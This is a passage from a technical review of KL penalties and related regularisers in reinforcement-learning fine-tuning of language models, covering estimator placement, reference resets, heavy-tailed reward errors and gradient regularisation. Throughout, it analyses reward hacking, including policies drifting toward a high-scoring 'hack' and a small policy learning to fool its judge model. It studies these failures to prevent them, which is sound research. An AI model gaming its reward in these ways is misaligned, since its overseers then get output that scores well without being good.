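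K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds only noise. K3 in the loss pulls the policy back toward the reference, but its gradient is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), computed token by token on text the current policy wrote.

Shah and colleagues tested all four versions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the MATH dataset with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Version | Average effect | Result |
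|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct gradient of KL(policy ‖ reference) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None, apart from noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Can push the policy away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy) per token | Stable |

The formula for $\pi^*$ therefore doesn't describe GRPO with its usual penalty, K3 in the loss. If the hack and the honest attempt are each a single token, the hack settles where

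$$\frac{r_H - r_G}{\beta} = \frac{1-q}{1-h} - \frac{q}{h},$$

with $q$ its probability under the reference policy and $h$ its final share. For the same hack as before:

| β | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Using the K3 estimator as a loss term in effect penalises KL(reference ‖ policy), which mainly discourages the policy from abandoning the reference model's behaviour. The penalty therefore does little to prevent a hack that is rare under the reference model, but it preserves some honest behaviour even when β is small.

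GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. If a large group contains only these two behaviours, each with a fixed reward, the hack's share at β = 0.1 rises from 80% to 99%. A value of β that works with one combination of estimator, placement and reward scaling may not work with another.

In 250-step runs at β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues got better results from K1 in the reward than from K3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on three science sections of MMLU. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. They attribute the improvement to the correct gradient of K1 in the reward, but the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally in the two versions. KL(reference ‖ policy) stayed lower in the Qwen runs with K3, and lower values of β gave better scores with both estimators, so K3 may have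 scored worse because it held the policy closer to its starting point. A comparison at equal KL would separate the two explanations.

### A penalty as early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a learned reward model, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without improving the gold score, so the gap between the two grew. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

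Their plots suggest a rule of thumb for β. In the later part of a run, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. If it rises by $a$ per unit of $d$, the penalised objective is $a d - \beta d^2$, which is largest at

$$d = \frac{a}{2\beta}.$$

In the invented example where $a = 1$ and quality peaks at $d = 4.48$, a β of about 0.11 makes the policy settle at the peak. Halving β doubles the distance and leaves only 61% of the best gain. Choosing β therefore takes about as much knowledge of the safe distance as choosing when to stop, but the penalty removes the need to stop the run at the right moment.

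Gao and colleagues also observed that PPO's built-in limit on each round of updates seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

### Conflicting results with verifiable rewards

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ-32B to write fast programs for graphics processors. With longer training, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The first sign was a change in how it opened its reasoning. The original model always started with "Okay, ", but after about 40 steps it began to use variants such as "Okay Amigos". These became more common from about step 48, and the nonsense appeared some 15 steps later.

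Baronio and colleagues tried KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 in the loss. Neither made training more stable, and at 0.001 the reward levelled off while the run without a penalty kept improving. Changing how they normalised for response length and limiting the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) to 0.05 together delayed the nonsensical output until step 100.

A limit on the gradient norm prevents an occasional huge gradient from dominating Adam's running averages. It doesn't simply make the steps smaller, because Adam rescales them. If gradient spikes caused the instability, a small KL penalty would have had little effect on them. But Baronio and colleagues introduced the limit and the penalty together, so it is uncertain how much the limit contributed.

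Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Ring-Zero*. They trained base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters on mathematics, using a penalty with β = 0.0001 in the first stage. Training remained stable with the penalty, but when they removed it in a test on the 104-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probabilities from the training and inference engines grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed.

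Tang and colleagues trained the trillion-parameter model with a penalty only in the first stage. The next stage was stable without one, so the model's size doesn't seem to be why it had needed the penalty. Between the two stages, they fine-tuned the base model on shortened correct answers from the first stage, which reduced the mismatch between the engines. They also changed the loss so that it no longer favoured long responses.

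The starting model doesn't explain the conflict either. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, argue that a penalty is useful for a model that can already reason, while a base model has to move too far for one to help. In their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a penalty of 0.0001 slowed the loss of entropy. But Tang and colleagues did the reverse, using the penalty on a base model and dropping it once the model could reason. In *Kevin*, a penalty failed to stabilise a reasoning model.

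A better explanation is how old the training responses are:

| Experiment | β | Source of the responses | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, on-policy | 0.05–1 | Current policy | Scores fell as β rose |
| Baronio and colleagues | 0.001, 0.01 | Two updates per batch | Slower learning, no gain in stability |
| Liu, Diao and colleagues | 0.0001 | Four updates per batch | Slower loss of entropy |
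| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous | 0.005 | Older versions of the policy | Prevented instability |
| Tang and colleagues, first stage | 0.0001 | 8 or 16 updates per batch | Prevented collapse |

Shah and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence because they tested both on-policy and asynchronous training. In on-policy training on a code-reasoning task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best without a KL penalty. In asynchronous training on arithmetic puzzles, where the policy that generates the responses lags behind the one being trained, the same model was unstable without a penalty. Using either the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss stabilised it. The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

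A pull towards a fixed reference plausibly works by slowing the feedback between old responses and biased updates. Tang and colleagues had further reasons to need this pull, because their first-stage algorithm strongly reinforced unlikely tokens and they gradually raised the response limit to 64,000 tokens. They also had to correct the probability ratio for engine mismatch, and a run without that correction collapsed within about 800 steps.

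Run length may account for part of the conflict too. Baronio and colleagues trained for at most 100 updates, compared with 3,600 steps in the first stage of the trillion-parameter run. If a penalty works by preventing slow drift, its benefit could fail to show up in a short run. But the instability in *Kevin* appeared within those 100 updates, so the experiment is evidence that a penalty doesn't prevent every kind of instability.

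The experiments also measure different kinds of failure. Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalty improves the trade-off between true quality and drift, and in their setting it didn't. The experiments with verifiable rewards tested whether a penalty keeps a run from breaking down, which it can do without improving that trade-off.

### Resetting the reference

As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows until it cancels the push from the reward. In a long run, this may happen while the model is still learning useful things. Liu, Diao and colleagues therefore replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which makes the penalty zero again. They do this when validation scores fall sharply or stop improving, and reset the optimiser's running averages at the same time.

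The model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs, all at a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. Near the end of the first run, its score on competitive programming problems dropped abruptly. Validation scores improved again after the reference model and optimiser were reset, with other settings unchanged. This supports resetting in general, but it doesn't show which of the two resets was responsible.

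Later runs also changed the data, the number of responses per prompt and the reward. In the third run, for example, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The remedy was a reward term that penalised responses without a proper ending.

Resets remove the fixed resting point. If training reaches the optimum before each of $k$ resets and once more afterwards, the final policy is proportional to

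$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(k+1)\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. One reset thus has the same effect as halving β. The hack that settled at 13% with β = 0.1 reaches 96% after one reset and over 99.9% after two.

With regular resets, the KL penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer limits how far it can go. Tang and colleagues updated their reference every 400 steps, so over 3,600 steps their penalty mostly kept the policy close to recent versions of itself. This is enough to slow a numerical breakdown, but it gives little protection against reward hacking or the gradual loss of abilities that the original model had and the latest reference has already lost. Developers who reset the reference can still keep the original model and log the policy's KL divergence from it without penalising it.

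### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Even with a fixed reference, the penalty limits the proxy reward only if very high scores are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it fails to do so when scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. The constant $Z$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ is then infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

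The policy can exploit a heavy tail by giving an extremely high-scoring response very occasionally. Suppose it raises the share of responses scoring above $t$ to $1/t$. This adds at least about 1 to the average score, because each such response contributes more than $t$. If $q$ is the original probability of scoring above $t$, the KL divergence from the reference is approximately

$$\frac{1}{t}\Big(\log\frac{1}{tq} - 1\Big).$$

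| Threshold $t$ | Share needed | KL if $q = 1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL by choosing rarer and more extreme responses, while with the light tail the KL needed stays near 1 nat. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the average proxy reward can rise without limit while true quality stays at the level of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

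They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the penalised optimum reaches arbitrarily high quality as β shrinks. But they say the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. A reward model that favours long answers, for instance, makes errors that depend on the kind of answer.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to find out which case applies: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. On random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

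Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so they also used an adversarial search to find text that Starling scores highly. The best text it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

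These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested, but they don't rule out ordinary overoptimisation. Light-tailed scores can still contain errors that get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think this happened in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, and they suggest bounded rewards as a remedy.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound used earlier for forgetting implies that raising the average reward by 0.1 requires a KL of at least 0.02 nats. A bounded reward can still be wrong, but the policy can't raise its average much while the KL stays near zero.

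### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer the policy towards regions where the proxy reward is accurate, instead of keeping it near the start. They maximise

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The second term favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly change the reward.

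Their argument for a link between flatness and accuracy runs as follows:

1. At a flat maximum, small changes to the policy don't change the reward much. Under some assumptions, similar responses must then receive similar proxy rewards.
2. Assume that true quality also varies smoothly, so that two similar responses differ in quality by at most a small amount $\ell$.
3. If the proxy scores of two such responses differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $\ell$, the proxy must be overstating how much better one of them is.
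4. If the policy produces such pairs with probability $P$, the reward model's loss on preference comparisons exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least $2\,(\sigma(K)-\sigma(\ell))^2 P$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

For example, with $K = 3$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

The proof requires continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also needs a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. It covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks, and Ackermann and colleagues say they don't show whether the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong.

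The two-behaviour model shows why flat but wrong regions are a concern. If the policy has a single log-odds parameter, the gradient is $h(1-h)(r_H-r_G)$, which is close to zero when the hack is very rare or nearly universal. With a reward advantage of 0.5 and $\gamma = 20$, a hack that starts at 0.1% settles near 6%, but one that starts above about 40% takes over. A rare correct method with the same reward advantage would also get stuck near 6%, so the regularisation helps only to the extent that hacks produce larger gradients than real improvements do.

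Computing the new term exactly would take a lot of compute, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it. For each update, they shift the weights slightly along the gradient, compute the gradient again and use the difference between the two gradients. Limiting the gradient norm, as in *Kevin*, takes less compute but only shortens a large gradient without changing its direction.

In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy was trained on grade-school mathematics with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had access to the correct answers. The gradient norm rose as the policy learned to fool the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. With gradient regularisation, accuracy did not collapse and the final model was better.

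Ackermann and colleagues report that gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty with all three kinds of reward they tested. With a learned reward model, GPT preferred the resulting responses more often. With rule-based mathematics rewards, the policy was less likely to favour the required format over correct answers. With a language model as judge, the policy didn't learn to exploit the judge. The results are promising, but they come from a single research group, and the experiment with the judge used a very small policy and a weak judge.

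They offer another explanation for why reference resets help. In their experiments on summarisation, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. If this holds more widely, a policy can move far from its starting point without making the reward model less reliable, provided it moves in the right direction. Distance from the reference would then predict reward hacking less well than the curves of quality against KL suggest.

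### KL penalties and forgetting

Experiments on whether KL penalties reduce forgetting have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues mostly saw no benefit, while Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty reduced forgetting but also reduced how much the model learned.

Shah and colleagues' MMLU results suggest a similar drawback. Raising β lowered scores on science questions as well as mathematics, although a penalty that mainly protected existing knowledge should have helped with science. These results don't isolate the effect of forgetting, because practice in mathematics may also improve answers in physics and chemistry, and a strong penalty would suppress that improvement.

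The results may be weak partly because the penalty is applied to the wrong prompts. Training software normally computes it on the new task, where the policy has to change, whereas the bound from Luo, Wang and colleagues concerns KL on the old task. Adding a sample of old prompts and penalising KL only on those would protect earlier behaviour more directly, without penalising what the policy learns on the new task. This would need no rewards or reference answers for the old prompts but, like replay, would protect only the abilities that the sample covers.
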